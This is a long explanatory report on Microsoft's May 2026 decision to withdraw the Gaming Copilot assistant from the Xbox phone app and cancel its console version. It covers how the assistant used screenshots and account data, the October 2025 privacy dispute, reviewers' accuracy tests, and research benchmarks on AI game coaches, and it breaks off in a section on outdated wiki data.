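# Xbox's withdrawal of the Copilot AI assistant from phones and consoles

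## What Microsoft announced in May 2026

On 5 May 2026, Asha Sharma, the chief executive of Microsoft's video-game business, Xbox, announced that Xbox would withdraw its AI assistant, Gaming Copilot, from phones and stop building a version for consoles. Gaming Copilot answered players' questions about the games they were playing, and Microsoft had been testing it with the public for almost a year. Less than eight weeks before the announcement, a Microsoft product manager had promised to bring it to consoles by the end of 2026.

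Sharma announced the decision on X, in a post that was mostly about staff. Windows Central's *Xbox ends Copilot on console and the reasoning reveals how Asha Sharma* reproduces the five-sentence post in full. Sharma wrote that Xbox had to move faster, get closer to its community and deal with "friction for both players and developers". She then turned to that day's promotions and outside hires, a mix she thought important for getting "the business back on track". She ended by saying that, as part of the same shift, Xbox would start to "retire features that don't align with where we're headed". It would "begin winding down Copilot on mobile" and "stop development of Copilot on console".

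Windows Central's *We need to evolve* quotes a separate memo about the reorganisation that staff received the same day, but the public commitments on Copilot are in the X post.

Sharma wrote only "Copilot", which is also the name of Microsoft's general chatbot and its phone app. She meant the Xbox feature. Her post is only about Xbox, and both Engadget's *Xbox is ditching Microsoft's Copilot AI* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Xbox CEO Asha Sharma kills Copilot for Gaming* report it that way.

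### Two commitments and three omissions

Sharma mentioned winding down a feature and stopping work on one in the same sentence, but the two affect users differently. Winding down a released feature gradually removes something people already have, so the company has to decide when the button disappears, what to tell users, and what to do with their stored conversations. When a company stops developing an unreleased feature, its engineers move to other work and the public loses only the expectation of getting it.

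The mobile version had been released, though it was unfinished. Xbox first made it public on 28 May 2025, in the test edition of its phone app for iPhones and Android devices (Xbox, *Testing for Copilot for Gaming (Beta) Begins Rolling Out on Mobile Devices*, 2025). That September, Xbox said the ordinary app would get it the following month, for adults everywhere except mainland China. It was still labelled "beta", a term for software released while the company is still testing it.

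The console version never got that far. Xbox's September announcement, *Your Personal Gaming Sidekick Awaits* (2025), mentions consoles only as something for "the near future". Sonali Yadav, who managed Xbox's gaming AI products, made a firmer promise at the 2026 Game Developers Conference in San Francisco. She said Gaming Copilot would reach "the current-generation consoles", the Xbox Series X and Series S, later that year, according to GamingBolt's *Gaming Copilot is Coming to Xbox Series X/S in 2026* (2026). The conference programme, GDC's *Gaming AI at Xbox* (2026), lists her session on 12 March, 54 days before Microsoft dropped the plan.

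The distinction also affects how easily outsiders can check whether Xbox keeps its word. Anyone with the phone app can open it and see whether Gaming Copilot is still there. The console commitment is much harder to check, since unreleased software looks the same from outside whether or not a team is still working on it. On mobile, Sharma promised only to *begin* winding down Gaming Copilot, and finishing could take a long time.

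Sharma gave no date for the end of the mobile version and little explanation for the decision. She wrote that the feature did not fit "where we're headed", but described that direction only in terms of speed, community and friction. She did not say how many people used Gaming Copilot, estimate what it cost to run, or say that anything was wrong with it. She said more in an interview a month later.

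She also did not mention the PC version. It ran as a widget, a small window, inside Game Bar, which Microsoft's *Better gaming sessions with Game Bar* describes as a gaming overlay that comes with Windows. Players press the Windows key and G to open Game Bar over a running game, where they can record clips, change the volume or chat with friends. The same version ran on the ROG Xbox Ally, a handheld Windows gaming PC that ASUS makes with Xbox branding. Tom's Hardware noted the omission in its report on the announcement and called the assistant's future on PC and the Ally unclear. That seems right, since her silence is about as consistent with a decision to keep the PC version as with no decision having been made.

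| Version of Gaming Copilot | State when Sharma posted | What she committed Xbox to |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile (Xbox phone app) | Released, in beta | Begin winding it down |
| Console (Xbox Series X and Series S) | Promised for 2026, unreleased | Stop developing it |
| PC (Game Bar, including the ROG Xbox Ally) | Released, in beta | Nothing |

### Xbox, Copilot and the product between them

Xbox is the name of the games consoles Microsoft has sold since 2001, and now also of its whole gaming division. The division was called Microsoft Gaming until 23 April 2026, twelve days before Sharma's post, according to an editor's note that Microsoft added to the notice of her appointment.

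In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) divides Xbox into hardware and "content and services". Content and services includes games from Microsoft's own studios and other publishers, subscriptions, advertising, and cloud gaming, in which the game runs in a data centre and the player's device shows the picture. The main subscription, Game Pass, gives members access to a library of games. Revenue depends mainly on subscriptions and sales of games and in-game content. People can play on a console, a Windows PC or other devices.

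According to Xbox's *Your world of gaming*, players can use the phone app to browse the Game Pass library, send a download to their console at home and get a notification when new games arrive. The app also had a button for Gaming Copilot.

Gaming accounts for only 6% of Microsoft's revenue, according to the journalist Hinchliffe (2026), but Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, put Xbox's monthly users at more than 500 million in February 2026. The business was shrinking when Sharma wrote about getting it back on track. In the latest quarter before her post, gaming revenue had fallen to $5.3 billion from $5.7 billion a year earlier, and hardware revenue had dropped by a third. Fortune (2026) described Xbox as under pressure from PlayStation and Nintendo, and from cheaper, more casual systems.

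Microsoft Copilot is a general-purpose AI chatbot like ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. It began in February 2023 as Bing Chat, an addition to Microsoft's search engine, and took its present name later that year. Microsoft has since used "Copilot" as a brand for AI features across its products, from office software to Windows. In its accounts, Microsoft groups the chatbot with Bing and the Edge browser under search advertising, which is a separate business from Xbox. Sharma's decision therefore removed one use of the Copilot name from Xbox products and did not change the chatbot.

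Gaming Copilot, originally called Copilot for Gaming, was a version of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot for Xbox players. Players could type or speak questions about a game. The chatbot also suggested what to play next and could look up a player's achievements, play history and subscription. Microsoft released only beta versions, which were open only to adults.

Sharma had run Xbox since February 2026, when she succeeded Phil Spencer. Before that, she was president of CoreAI, Microsoft's engineering group for AI and developer tools.

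### Two easy misreadings

The assistant had never been available on consoles, so they did not lose a working feature, though some of the coverage gave that impression. Engadget correctly wrote beneath its headline that the assistant was "no longer coming to consoles", but the article said Xbox would remove it from the mobile app and from consoles. Before the announcement, Xbox's product page, *Gaming Copilot (Beta)*, listed the phone app, Game Bar on Windows 11 and the ROG Xbox Ally handhelds as the places to find the assistant, and did not list any consoles.

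Windows Central made the opposite mistake. Its article refers to "plans for Copilot within the Xbox app" and to what the assistant "would have allowed" players to do, as though the phone version too had been only a proposal, when people had already been using it for months.

The phone app was meant to be a second screen for both console and PC players. On its page about the app, Xbox told people to tap the Gaming Copilot button whenever they were playing "on Xbox console or PC". A console player could already use a phone to ask for help with a boss fight. Winding down the mobile version removes no feature from the console itself, but some console players will lose that help at the same time as they lose the planned replacement that would have put it on their television.

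Sharma's post did not say that Xbox was giving up on AI. As of 5 May, she had announced nothing about the PC version of Gaming Copilot. Windows Central inferred from the post that Microsoft was stepping back from pushing AI into Xbox "for now", which is understandable but goes further than anything Sharma wrote.

Other AI work was also going ahead. Kotaku (2026), reporting the cancellation, pointed to AutoSR, a feature that adjusts the balance between how sharp a game looks and how smoothly it runs. Xbox had just released it to volunteer testers on the ROG Xbox Ally X, the more expensive of the two handhelds. Xbox had planned to bring it to consoles later in 2026, but it was uncertain whether that would still happen. Unlike Gaming Copilot, which depended on players wanting a conversation, AutoSR works without players having to talk to it.

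Sharma made much the same distinction in an interview with Bloomberg, which *It Was An Xbox Decision* (Parreno, 2026) covered on 5 June. Video Games Chronicle's *‘Our console players aren’t excited about that’* reports that, when asked about dropping the assistant, she said she "absolutely" believed in AI and gave neural rendering as an example of where Xbox should invest. Neural rendering uses a trained neural network to produce part of the image. For instance, a console can draw a game at a lower resolution and use the network to fill in the detail, which reduces the load on the hardware.

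Sharma's appointments suggest the same thing. Four of the executives who joined Xbox on the day of the post came from CoreAI, including the new heads of design and engineering. One of the four was to lead a team that would simplify how Xbox builds software. Engadget took this to mean that AI might play little part in what Xbox shows the public and a larger part in how the division runs and in the tools it gives developers. That was a guess based on people's job histories, though a reasonable one. It also fits what Sharma told staff on her first day in February, when she objected to bad uses of AI but left room for others. She promised not to flood Xbox with "soulless AI slop", and said games were art "crafted by humans" with technology that Microsoft would supply.

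### What a judge of the decision has to find out

The announcement contains too little detail to judge on its own, so it helps to look first at what Xbox was giving up, specifically how Gaming Copilot worked out what was happening in a game and what it sent to Microsoft to do so. Players need to place more trust in an assistant that reads their screen than in a written guide, and its benefits have to be weighed against that.

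If Copilot's answers were often wrong, players lost little when Xbox withdrew it. If the answers were good, whether players wanted them is a separate question that needs its own evidence, because people can ignore a reliable assistant and complaints on social media can come from people who never tried it.

Those answers make it possible to test Sharma's reasons, including the ones she gave only afterward, and to see whether they support withdrawing Copilot from both phones and consoles or only from consoles. Other companies have also put assistants into games and consoles, and their experience bears on whether the problem was the idea or Microsoft's execution. The remaining questions are whether Gaming Copilot actually left the phone app and what happened to the PC version, which Sharma never mentioned.

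## How Gaming Copilot worked and what it sent to Microsoft

Gaming Copilot combined a player's question with information about the game and the player's Xbox account, then replied in text or speech. On a PC, it could also use screenshots of the game. Xbox released the assistant in stages during 2025, starting on phones. How much it could help a stuck player depended on the device.

### From a podcast to a console plan

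Xbox unveiled the assistant on 13 March 2025 in an episode of its official podcast, which Rubenstein (2025) wrote up for Xbox's news site in *New Copilot for Gaming Aims to Save You Time*. Fatima Kardar, the vice president in charge of gaming AI, wanted the assistant to help players when they get stuck and to cut the time they spend finding, downloading and updating games. The episode showed it coaching people as they played, but a note beneath the videos described them as "product concepts only". Xbox first gave testers a chatbot in a phone app.

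The mobile app test began on 28 May, in English in 53 markets, according to Android Authority's *You can start testing Xbox's new Copilot chatbot in the mobile app* (2025). Testers could ask about any game, including the one they were playing. Microsoft suggested in Xbox Wire's *Xbox June Update* that they ask for tips, or for a video to help with the next quest.

The PC test opened on 6 August to Xbox Insiders, volunteers who try unfinished features. By then Xbox had renamed the assistant Gaming Copilot. According to Xbox Wire's *Gaming Copilot (Beta) Begins Rolling Out to Xbox Insiders on Game Bar*, players could now talk to the assistant without leaving the game, and it could now use screenshots to answer them. Windows handhelds got a more limited version.

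Xbox began the general PC release on 18 September and rolled it out over several weeks. It scheduled the ordinary phone app for October, and the ROG Xbox Ally went on sale on 16 October. KitGuru's *Microsoft confirms Gaming Copilot is expanding to Xbox Series X|S* (2026) dates the start of the beta on all three kinds of device to October, which suggests Xbox kept to its schedule. The phone version had therefore been open to ordinary users for about seven months when Asha Sharma announced its withdrawal.

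Sonali Yadav announced the console version on 12 March 2026, a day short of a year after the podcast. GamingBolt reported her saying that Xbox would "continue to bring it to more services". The public learned little about how the console version would work. Pure Xbox's *Xbox 'Copilot' Demonstration Hints At How It'll Work On Your Series X|S* (2026) included footage of the assistant helping stuck players in the racing game Forza Horizon 5, the pirate game Sea of Thieves and the fantasy game Diablo IV. The site treated the footage as only a hint because the full presentation was not yet online.

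### One question, step by step

A player stuck on a boss, a powerful enemy that guards the way forward, might ask, "How do I beat this boss?" The question doesn't include the name of the game or the boss, so the assistant has to get both from somewhere else. Microsoft described what information Gaming Copilot could use but said much less about how the system combined it. In the table, "documented" means Microsoft or Xbox described the step, and "inferred" means it follows from other evidence.

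| Step | On a PC | On a phone beside the game | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question | Type or speak through Game Bar | Type or speak in the Xbox app | Documented |
| Identify the game | Probably from the program that is running | Probably from the player's Xbox account | Result documented, method inferred |
| Read account data | Profile, play history, achievements | The same | Documented; its use for this question inferred |
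| Take a screenshot | Yes, at least in voice conversations | No | PC documented, phone inferred |
| Consult web sources | For some answers | For some answers | Documented |
| Compose an answer | A language model combines the material | The same | Inferred |
| Reply | Text or speech, with links if it used web pages | The same | Documented |

Typing into Game Bar means taking one's hands off the controls, so Xbox encouraged PC players to talk to the assistant. With push-to-talk, the player presses a keyboard shortcut of their choice, waits for a sound or a microphone icon, and asks the question. The session ends after the reply unless the player keeps talking. On the ROG Xbox Ally, a long press of the Library button starts the same kind of session, according to Xbox. The player can also pin a small version of the widget over the game and leave a voice conversation running until they close it.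 A pinned conversation can last all evening, which gives the assistant more opportunity to capture the game than a push-to-talk session of a question or two.

Gaming Copilot then identified the game without the player having to name it. Xbox advertised this ability but didn't explain how it worked. On a PC, the assistant probably used Windows' record of which program is running. The phone version probably relied on the player's account. Xbox's servers hold the necessary information, since Xbox can show people which of their friends are playing a particular game, a feature Xbox Wire described in June 2025.

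The account could supply more than the game's name. Microsoft said in its privacy FAQ for Copilot that the assistant would use a person's Xbox activity, such as their profile, play history and achievements, which are awards a game gives for reaching certain points or performing certain feats. Xbox's examples included asking for the last achievement someone earned in the space game Starfield or the date their Game Pass subscription renews. Many games give an achievement for defeating a boss, so an assistant could also use the list to estimate a player's progress and avoid recommending a weapon they will not find for another ten hours, though Xbox did not document that use.

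None of this reveals which boss the player means, but on a PC a screenshot could. Xbox Wire explained that when a player asked a question in Voice Mode, the assistant could use screenshots so that the player could refer to events in the game "without needing to describe them in detail". A screenshot of a boss fight often shows the boss's name, the surroundings and the player's remaining health. Microsoft did not say how many screenshots the assistant took per question, or whether a typed question also triggered one.

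The system then has to convert the screenshot into a form a language model can use. One method is optical character recognition (OCR), in which software converts the words in an image into text. KitGuru described Gaming Copilot as using "automated screenshots and OCR", but Microsoft's announcements mention only screenshots. Many current AI models can read words directly from images, so the words on the screen were available to the model either way. The method matters mostly because OCR produces text that a company could keep after deleting the screenshot.

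It was also unclear where this processing took place. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft responds to Gaming Copilot controversy* suggested that the screenshots might stay on the PC, analysed by its neural processing unit (NPU), a chip component for running AI models. But a staff member then found that Gaming Copilot was available on an old gaming PC with no NPU. heise online's *Microsoft's Gaming Copilot takes screenshots* concluded that either the PC's ordinary processor and graphics card or Microsoft's servers did the work. The servers seem more likely, because recognising a puzzle or an enemy's movements takes a large model, and running one on the same graphics card as a demanding game would slow the game badly. Microsoft had not confirmed that it used its servers when the two outlets wrote.

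Gaming Copilot could draw on web pages for its advice, and Xbox promised links when it did. Microsoft said its general chatbot searches the web, summarises what it finds and cites the pages. Xbox presented Gaming Copilot as a version of that chatbot for games, so it very likely worked the same way. If so, its advice about a boss was only as good as the guides it found. Players read or heard the answer and could mark it as right or wrong.

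Microsoft stores Copilot conversations for 18 months by default, although players can delete theirs sooner. It also sends some conversations to human reviewers and offers no way to opt out. If a person's settings allow personalised advertising, Microsoft uses their conversation history to choose the adverts. These rules come from Microsoft's general Copilot FAQ, but that FAQ has an entry on Xbox, and Xbox's product page refers players to Microsoft's Copilot FAQs for further questions.

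### The same question on a phone

A console player with the Xbox app open on a phone could ask the same question, but the app apparently had only the player's words and account data, with no image of the game. Microsoft did not say so outright, but the August announcement and a later privacy statement both tied screenshots specifically to Game Bar, and Xbox's descriptions of the phone app mention no way to get an image from a console or PC. A September 2025 Xbox post was confusing on this point. It recommended Voice Mode "on either PC or mobile" and then told players to ask about what was happening on their screen, without specifying which device it meant. Someone reading only that post might expect the phone version to follow the game on the television.

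The phone user therefore had to supply the missing name, as in Xbox's sample question, "I'm stuck on [Game Boss] right now." This was easy when the name was on the screen, but harder when the player was lost in a cave or facing an unlabelled puzzle, because such problems are often hard to describe well enough to search for. In those situations the phone version was close to an ordinary web search, except that the player did not have to type the name of the game.

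Console players never had anything better than the phone version, which Xbox withdrew. The cancelled console version could have used screenshots, as the PC version did, because a console generates the picture on the television. The demonstration in March 2026 pointed towards help with specific situations, but Xbox did not publish enough to show that the console version would have used screenshots. If it had, it would have been more useful to console players than the phone version.

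The phone version also revealed less of the player's activity to Microsoft, since it sent a question and used account data Microsoft already had. The privacy dispute after the general release was about the PC version.

### The dispute of October 2025

Tom's Guide's *Gaming Copilot AI under fire* reported a complaint that a user called RedbullCola posted on the gaming forum ResetEra on 22 October 2025, five weeks into the general PC release. The user said that Gaming Copilot had installed itself on their PC, and that network traffic showed it automatically sending everything they did to Microsoft, including in a game covered by a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids testers from revealing an unreleased game. According to the post, Gaming Copilot also took screenshots, extracted the text and sent it to Microsoft, which by default used it to train its AI models.

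The evidence for these claims was uneven. RedbullCola posted an image of the settings menu with a training option switched on, which other people could compare with their own. Heise online pointed out that the claim about traffic came without details. A traffic monitor can show that a PC is sending data, how much and to what address. The data is normally encrypted, so unless the user decrypts it, the monitor cannot show whether it contains screenshots, text or a routine report that the software is running. TechRadar's *PC gamers claim Windows 11's Gaming Copilot is capturing gameplay* reports that other forum members disputed the accusation and that the administrators eventually locked the thread.

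Much of the argument came from the name of one option in Gaming Copilot's privacy menu, "Model training on text". RedbullCola took "text" to mean words on the screen. TweakTown's *Microsoft's Gaming Copilot watches you game and captures that data* acknowledged that it could equally mean the words a player types to the assistant, which would be much less alarming. A different menu, "Capture Settings", controlled the screenshots. According to Microsoft's account, turning off "Model training on text" would have stopped the company from training on a player's typed questions, but the assistant could still have taken screenshots to answer spoken ones.

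Microsoft confirmed in a statement to Tom's Hardware that Gaming Copilot could take screenshots, but only while someone was playing a game and "actively using" the assistant. It denied using the screenshots to train AI models, but said it might train on players' text and voice conversations with the assistant, which players could change in the privacy settings. Before Microsoft responded, a forum member had already found a similar denial in the Gaming Copilot FAQ. TechRadar quoted the FAQ's statement that screenshots "are not stored or used for model training".

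The statement and the FAQ contradict the most serious accusation, that Microsoft was training AI on pictures of people's games. They confirm two less serious ones, that the assistant captured the screen and that Microsoft trained on what players typed and said to it. They don't define what "actively using" means when a voice conversation stays pinned for hours, or explain what happened to any text the software read from a screenshot.

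### What outsiders tested

Several journalists checked the settings on their own machines and got conflicting results. In *Microsoft Is Training Its Gaming Copilot AI By Watching You Play Games*, the games journalist Carcasole found text training on and voice training off on one laptop. TweakTown found the same, with an option called "Personalization and memory" also on. But Neowin's *Microsoft denies accusations of screenshotting your gameplay to train Gaming Copilot* reported that training was off by default on all of the "several machines" it checked.

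Microsoft's general policy supports the first two reports. Microsoft trains its models on Copilot conversations unless the user has opted out or belongs to an excluded group, so the option would normally be on. Neowin might have got a different result because the users were not signed in or were in one of the few countries, including Brazil and South Korea, where Microsoft does not train on conversations. The machines might also have used accounts whose owners had opted out earlier, or Microsoft might have changed the default after the complaints. Neowin did not give enough detail to tell which. It is reasonable to conclude that text training was on by default for at least some people, but not that it was on for everyone.

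The option being switched on did not show that Microsoft was collecting screen text, though some coverage treated it as if it did. TweakTown wrote that Microsoft was capturing and analysing games whether or not the player was using the assistant, but acknowledged later in the same article that Microsoft had not explained what the setting did. The site itself had confirmed only whether the settings were on or off.

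Gaming Copilot may have been active even when nobody was using it. daily.dev's *Microsoft builds on Recall with Gaming Copilot*, a short summary of a post by the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, reports that the assistant sent data to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and that network traffic continued even with its window closed. The traffic could have been routine status reports, and the summary gives no sizes or contents. The summary also calls for some caution because it describes the feature as having no privacy options, when three outlets had found them.

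TechRadar's writer measured the effect on performance in a demo of the game Dead As Disco. With the training settings on, the game mostly ran at 80 to 85 frames per second and often dropped into the 70s. With them off, it stayed between 84 and 89 and occasionally reached 90. Few people would notice this difference of about 5% on a fast PC, but it could matter more on a handheld. If the settings only gave Microsoft permission to train on conversations, changing them should not affect a game's performance. Either they did more than Microsoft described or the difference was ordinary variation between two sessions, and a single informal comparison is not enough to tell which.

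A better and fairly simple test would have been to measure how much data the PC sent with the assistant closed, open but idle, and answering a question about the screen. Even if the data stayed encrypted, regular uploads large enough to hold a picture would have been strong evidence for RedbullCola's claim, and their absence would have been strong evidence against it. None of the outlets that covered the dispute reported running this test, so neither the accusation of constant capture nor Microsoft's assurance that capture happened only during active use has been proven.

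### What consent would have required

heise online expected the default settings to matter particularly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Under the GDPR, consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A box that the company has already ticked does not count, and withdrawing consent has to be as easy as giving it. Companies can also rely on other legal grounds, for example that they need the data to provide a service the person has requested. A missing consent box is therefore not proof that Microsoft broke the law. The standard is still a useful way to judge what players knew and chose, and it gives different answers for the screenshot, the text in it and the training.

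Before the first screenshot, players needed to know that asking a question could send Microsoft a picture of their game, where the picture would go and how long Microsoft would keep it. A player who knows this and presses the push-to-talk key comes close to giving valid consent, because they are deliberately starting a short session. A pinned conversation is harder to justify, because someone who asks a question at eight o'clock and leaves the widget open has not obviously agreed to a screenshot at nine. A visible signal at each capture would have fixed most of that problem.

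Gaming Copilot was installed automatically, so having it installed did not mean a user had consented to it. Installation alone did not capture anything. Microsoft called the assistant an "optional feature", but it was optional only in that people could leave it unused. Tom's Hardware found that removing it required removing all of Game Bar by entering commands with administrator rights.

A player also cannot consent for others. A screenshot of an online game can include other players' names and messages. In RedbullCola's case, the studio that owned the unreleased game had an interest in keeping it secret, and a tester bound by an NDA had no right to waive that interest. Letting developers block screenshots of their unfinished games would have protected them better than any notice to the player.

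Microsoft's promise not to store screenshots did not necessarily cover the text in them. If software extracted the words from a screenshot, kept them and deleted the image, Microsoft could still truthfully say it had not stored the screenshot. There is no evidence that Microsoft did this. But the assistant's replies create a similar problem, because an answer such as "this boss is weak to fire" records something about the screen and becomes part of the conversation.

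Microsoft's rules for Copilot Vision, a feature of its general chatbot that lets people show it images from a screen or camera, illustrate how this can happen. Microsoft promises not to store the images after the session or train models on them, but it may save a text transcript of the interaction. If Gaming Copilot worked the same way, a description of an unreleased game could have ended up in a conversation that Microsoft was allowed to train on, even if it never trained on the screenshot itself. Players could not have consented to that without knowing whether Microsoft treated descriptions of the screen as part of the conversation.

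Players needed the clearest choice about training, because Copilot could answer them without it. Valid consent would have required a separate option that was off by default and had a label explaining whose text it covered. On the machines that Carcasole and TweakTown checked, the option was already on and the label was ambiguous. Microsoft's list of countries where it does not train on conversations includes no EU countries, so players in the EU could not assume they were exempt.

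In August 2024, Microsoft promised in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* to "always ask first" before using consumers' data for training. The same document set up an opt-out system, in which Microsoft would notify people and wait at least 15 days before it began training on their data. Notice and a chance to refuse do protect people, but less than asking does, since anyone who misses the notice is included. RedbullCola apparently learned about the setting only after examining the PC's network traffic.

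Microsoft also changed the terms later. In an earlier version of its Copilot privacy FAQ, it promised that opting out would exclude past, present and future conversations from training, and that it would not train on uploaded files. A later version, still online after August 2026, limited the opt-out to future conversations and allowed training on uploaded images and files. That version does not specify whether a Gaming Copilot screenshot counts as an uploaded image, which Microsoft may train on, or a Copilot Vision image, which it promises not to train on. The assurance that Microsoft would not train on the screenshots came from the separate Gaming Copilot FAQ and the October 2025 statement. Anyone who had accepted training under the earlier terms had agreed to something narrower, so Microsoft would have needed to ask them again.

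## Checking whether the help was any good

A player who asks for help with a boss needs an answer that is correct for the version they are playing. Developers regularly release updates that can weaken a weapon or add an enemy, so a tip that worked last month can fail today. The answer also has to come quickly, because an online match goes on while the player waits. It should be short, especially if spoken, since a listener can't skim. Most players want to get past one obstacle without learning how the story ends. The assistant also has to do better than a search engine or a video, which can help without taking screenshots of the game.

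There is little public evidence on how well Gaming Copilot met these standards. A few journalists each asked it a few questions. Xbox must have known much more, and according to the programme, its March 2026 GDC talk would cover "what's worked, what hasn't". But GDC listed the session as "Not Recorded", and Kotaku's report on the talk includes figures on what people used the assistant for but not on how often it was right.

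### What reviewers asked it

Gizmodo's *Microsoft Thinks Gamers Don’t Actually Want to Play Their Games* contains the most detailed test of how well the assistant helps players. Its reporter tried the PC version on a ROG Xbox Ally X in October 2025 with the action game Hades II and the adventure game Indiana Jones and the Great Circle.

| Question | Gaming Copilot's answer | Reporter's verdict |
|---|---|---|
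| How do I get Kudos, a resource for decorating the camp in Hades II? | Complete more runs | True, but players can also sell items to a character called the Wretched Broker |
| How do I swap or put away weapons in Indiana Jones? | Use an "item wheel" on the bumper button | Wrong, the game uses the d-pad |
| How do I lean around corners in Indiana Jones? | Nudge the thumbstick | Wrong, the player has to click, not nudge |
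| Which settings best balance frame rate and picture quality in Indiana Jones? | Medium graphics, "Turbo" power and a resolution of 720p | Bad advice, the game already ran at about 40 frames per second at 1080p |

The mistakes about controls are the most damaging, because controls are basic facts that players can usually find in a game's own menus. However, players notice these mistakes as soon as they press the wrong button. The Hades II answer is harder to catch because it works, so the player keeps doing runs and never learns about the Broker. The settings advice is more debatable, since a lower resolution usually raises the frame rate and some people prefer that to a sharper picture.

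Windows Central's *A beefy Xbox Ally update from ASUS*, from early 2026, describes a general pattern without giving individual questions. Jez Corden, the site's executive editor, found the assistant decent for big games and easy information, but it often made things up about less popular games and finer details. Gizmodo's results suggest that a game's popularity did little to prevent errors, because the assistant got basic controls wrong in a major release.

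Tom's Guide gave the phone version a much better review in *This Xbox Mobile App AI Feature Gave Me Shockingly Good Game Recommendations*. The writer asked for character-driven action games like Devil May Cry and Ninja Gaiden. Gaming Copilot suggested Bayonetta, Metal Gear Rising: Revengeance and several others, explained each choice, cited its sources and pointed out which games were not on Xbox. It then picked out the ones on Game Pass and, when the writer wanted more, added Control and Yakuza 0. But the writer never asked for help with a game. Recommending games is easier, because many answers are acceptable and Xbox already has the catalogue and the player's history.

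All of these reviewers could have got different answers by asking again, because language models' replies vary. In *TactiNavi*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a game coach that the Chinese company Tencent runs inside an open-world game. When they reran the unchanged system on questions it had previously got wrong, it got 38.4% of them right. Gaming Copilot was a different system, so the percentage would not be the same, but its answers could vary too. Gizmodo showed that the assistant could fail at basic tasks, but nobody can calculate an error rate from four questions asked once each.

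None of these reviewers reported checking for spoilers, though it would have been easy to test whether the assistant gives a hint or the whole solution. That difference is what matters to a player who has decided to ask for help. Gizmodo argued against asking for directions at all, because it spoils the pleasure of discovery. Its example was a chase in Uncharted 4 where any downhill route works and the fun is in choosing one.

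There was also no proper comparison with a search or a video. PC Gamer judged that the assistant mostly did what a Google search does, but its writer could not test it because it had not yet reached their PCs. Inverse's *Xbox Is Integrating Copilot And It’s About As Useful As You’d Expect* argued, from what Xbox had shown so far, that teammates in an online game can already tell a player what went wrong. Microsoft's own demonstrations gave the sceptics some support. In one, which Gizmodo describes, a Final Fantasy XVI player with the map open asks how to reach the blacksmith, and the assistant replies that the objective is down the stairs, "literally right in front of you". The answer was correct and fairly short, but the player hardly needed it because the map already had an icon for the shop.

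### Greetings, delay and frame rate

Corden also complained that Gaming Copilot spent a long time greeting him and was "overly familiar and expressive", which he found cute at first and then frustrating when he wanted a quick fact. He sometimes opened the assistant by accident with the Ally's Library button, and ASUS released an update that let owners reassign the button.

Neither Corden nor Gizmodo timed Gaming Copilot's replies, but research on Tencent's coach gives an idea of what was achievable. Liu and colleagues report that it took a median of 2.07 seconds to write a reply, and that 95% of its replies took no more than 5.48 seconds. Those figures exclude other delays, such as sending the question. If Gaming Copilot had matched that median, a five-second greeting would have more than tripled the time before the player heard anything useful.

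Even a delay of a few seconds may put people off. *What Can I Do for You* (2026) tested an AI companion in a virtual-reality puzzle game, where replies took about 3 to 5 seconds. The researchers suspected that this delay, rather than any dislike of discussion, made players less keen to talk through the puzzle with it. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026), a review of 42 papers, mostly about AI-driven game characters, reports that 15-second waits harmed play in one experiment, where 40% of participants complained about delay. Only seven of the 42 papers gave any measured delay, which the games press also tends to leave out.

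TechRadar's informal comparison seems to be the only published measurement of the assistant's effect on performance. It found that frame rates fell by about 5% on a PC with the training settings on. The writer expected a larger drop on handhelds but did not test one. He also noted that players needed Microsoft's Edge browser to view the data the assistant had captured, and that running Edge in the background would not help performance. Even a 5% drop would reduce the 40 frames per second Gizmodo reported in Indiana Jones to 38. Figures for memory use and battery life would have been more useful to Ally owners, but no reviewer appears to have published any.

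### Was the model or the product at fault?

Some bad answers come from the AI model, which may misread a screenshot or invent a fact. Others come from the way the product searches, the instructions Microsoft gives it and the data it can use. Microsoft could fix these product faults without waiting for a better model. Journalists could only see the finished answer, so the best evidence for separating model faults from product faults comes from experiments that change one part of a system and keep the rest the same.

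*GameHorizon Suite* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, September 2026) tested 47 models on multiple-choice questions made from 5,000 hours of recordings of 100 experienced players in 21 big-budget games. The models differed widely in how well they followed the games, and those that scored higher on the questions also tended to play better. The models were worse at planning the next actions than at choosing the current one, which is a problem for a stuck player, who usually needs a plan. But telling the models in words what the player was trying to achieve raised their planning scores by 7.2 percentage points, and a player's question provides some of that information.

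A model needs to know the game as well as recognise the scene. *SVFSearch* (Mao, Dai and colleagues, May 2026) tested both abilities with 5,000 multiple-choice questions about paused frames from Chinese gaming videos. The best model working from memory, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.5% right. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, got 59.9% from memory, 66.5% with a fixed search routine, and 79.1% when it could choose its own searches and revise its plan, slightly ahead of Gemini without search. Accuracy rose to 95.4% when the researchers supplied the right information.

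With the same model, the two search methods scored almost 13 points apart, which suggests that Microsoft could have improved Gaming Copilot a good deal by improving its search. Any real assistant would probably do worse than the models did in this test, though, because a player's question doesn't come with four possible answers, and the open web is messier than the prepared library that Mao and colleagues let their models search.

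In November 2026, Liu and colleagues replayed 197 strategy questions that real players had asked Tencent's coach. They used the same model and player data and changed only the form of the game knowledge. The coach answered 57.9% correctly when given isolated facts about characters and mechanics, and 82.0% when given strategies that experts and software had prepared in advance, each with its conditions for use. An AI judge marked the answers, and in a separate check it agreed with human experts on about 86% of answers.

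Ordinary written guides did just as well on those questions, at 82.5%. But when the researchers altered the player's situation, for instance by removing a resource the strategy required, the coach misapplied 18.1% of strategies from written guides and 10.4% of those with explicit conditions. This comparison used only 36 original questions, and one of the statistical tests fell just short of the usual threshold, so the advantage is likely but not certain. The result is still relevant to Xbox, which could have used its records of players' achievements and play history to rule out advice that didn't apply.

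Most of what the reviewers disliked looks like a product fault. Microsoft could have told the model to answer first and skip the greeting, and given it a list of each game's controls, which rarely change. The assistant's tendency to invent answers about obscure games is more of a model fault and is harder to fix.

### When the guide is older than the patch

A Minecraft player might ask how many armour points copper horse armour gives. The correct answer is 4, but the game's volunteer-written wiki had nothing on the item until July 2025. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, October 2026) tested AI models on a question like this when they could search only a copy of the wiki from 31 March 2025.

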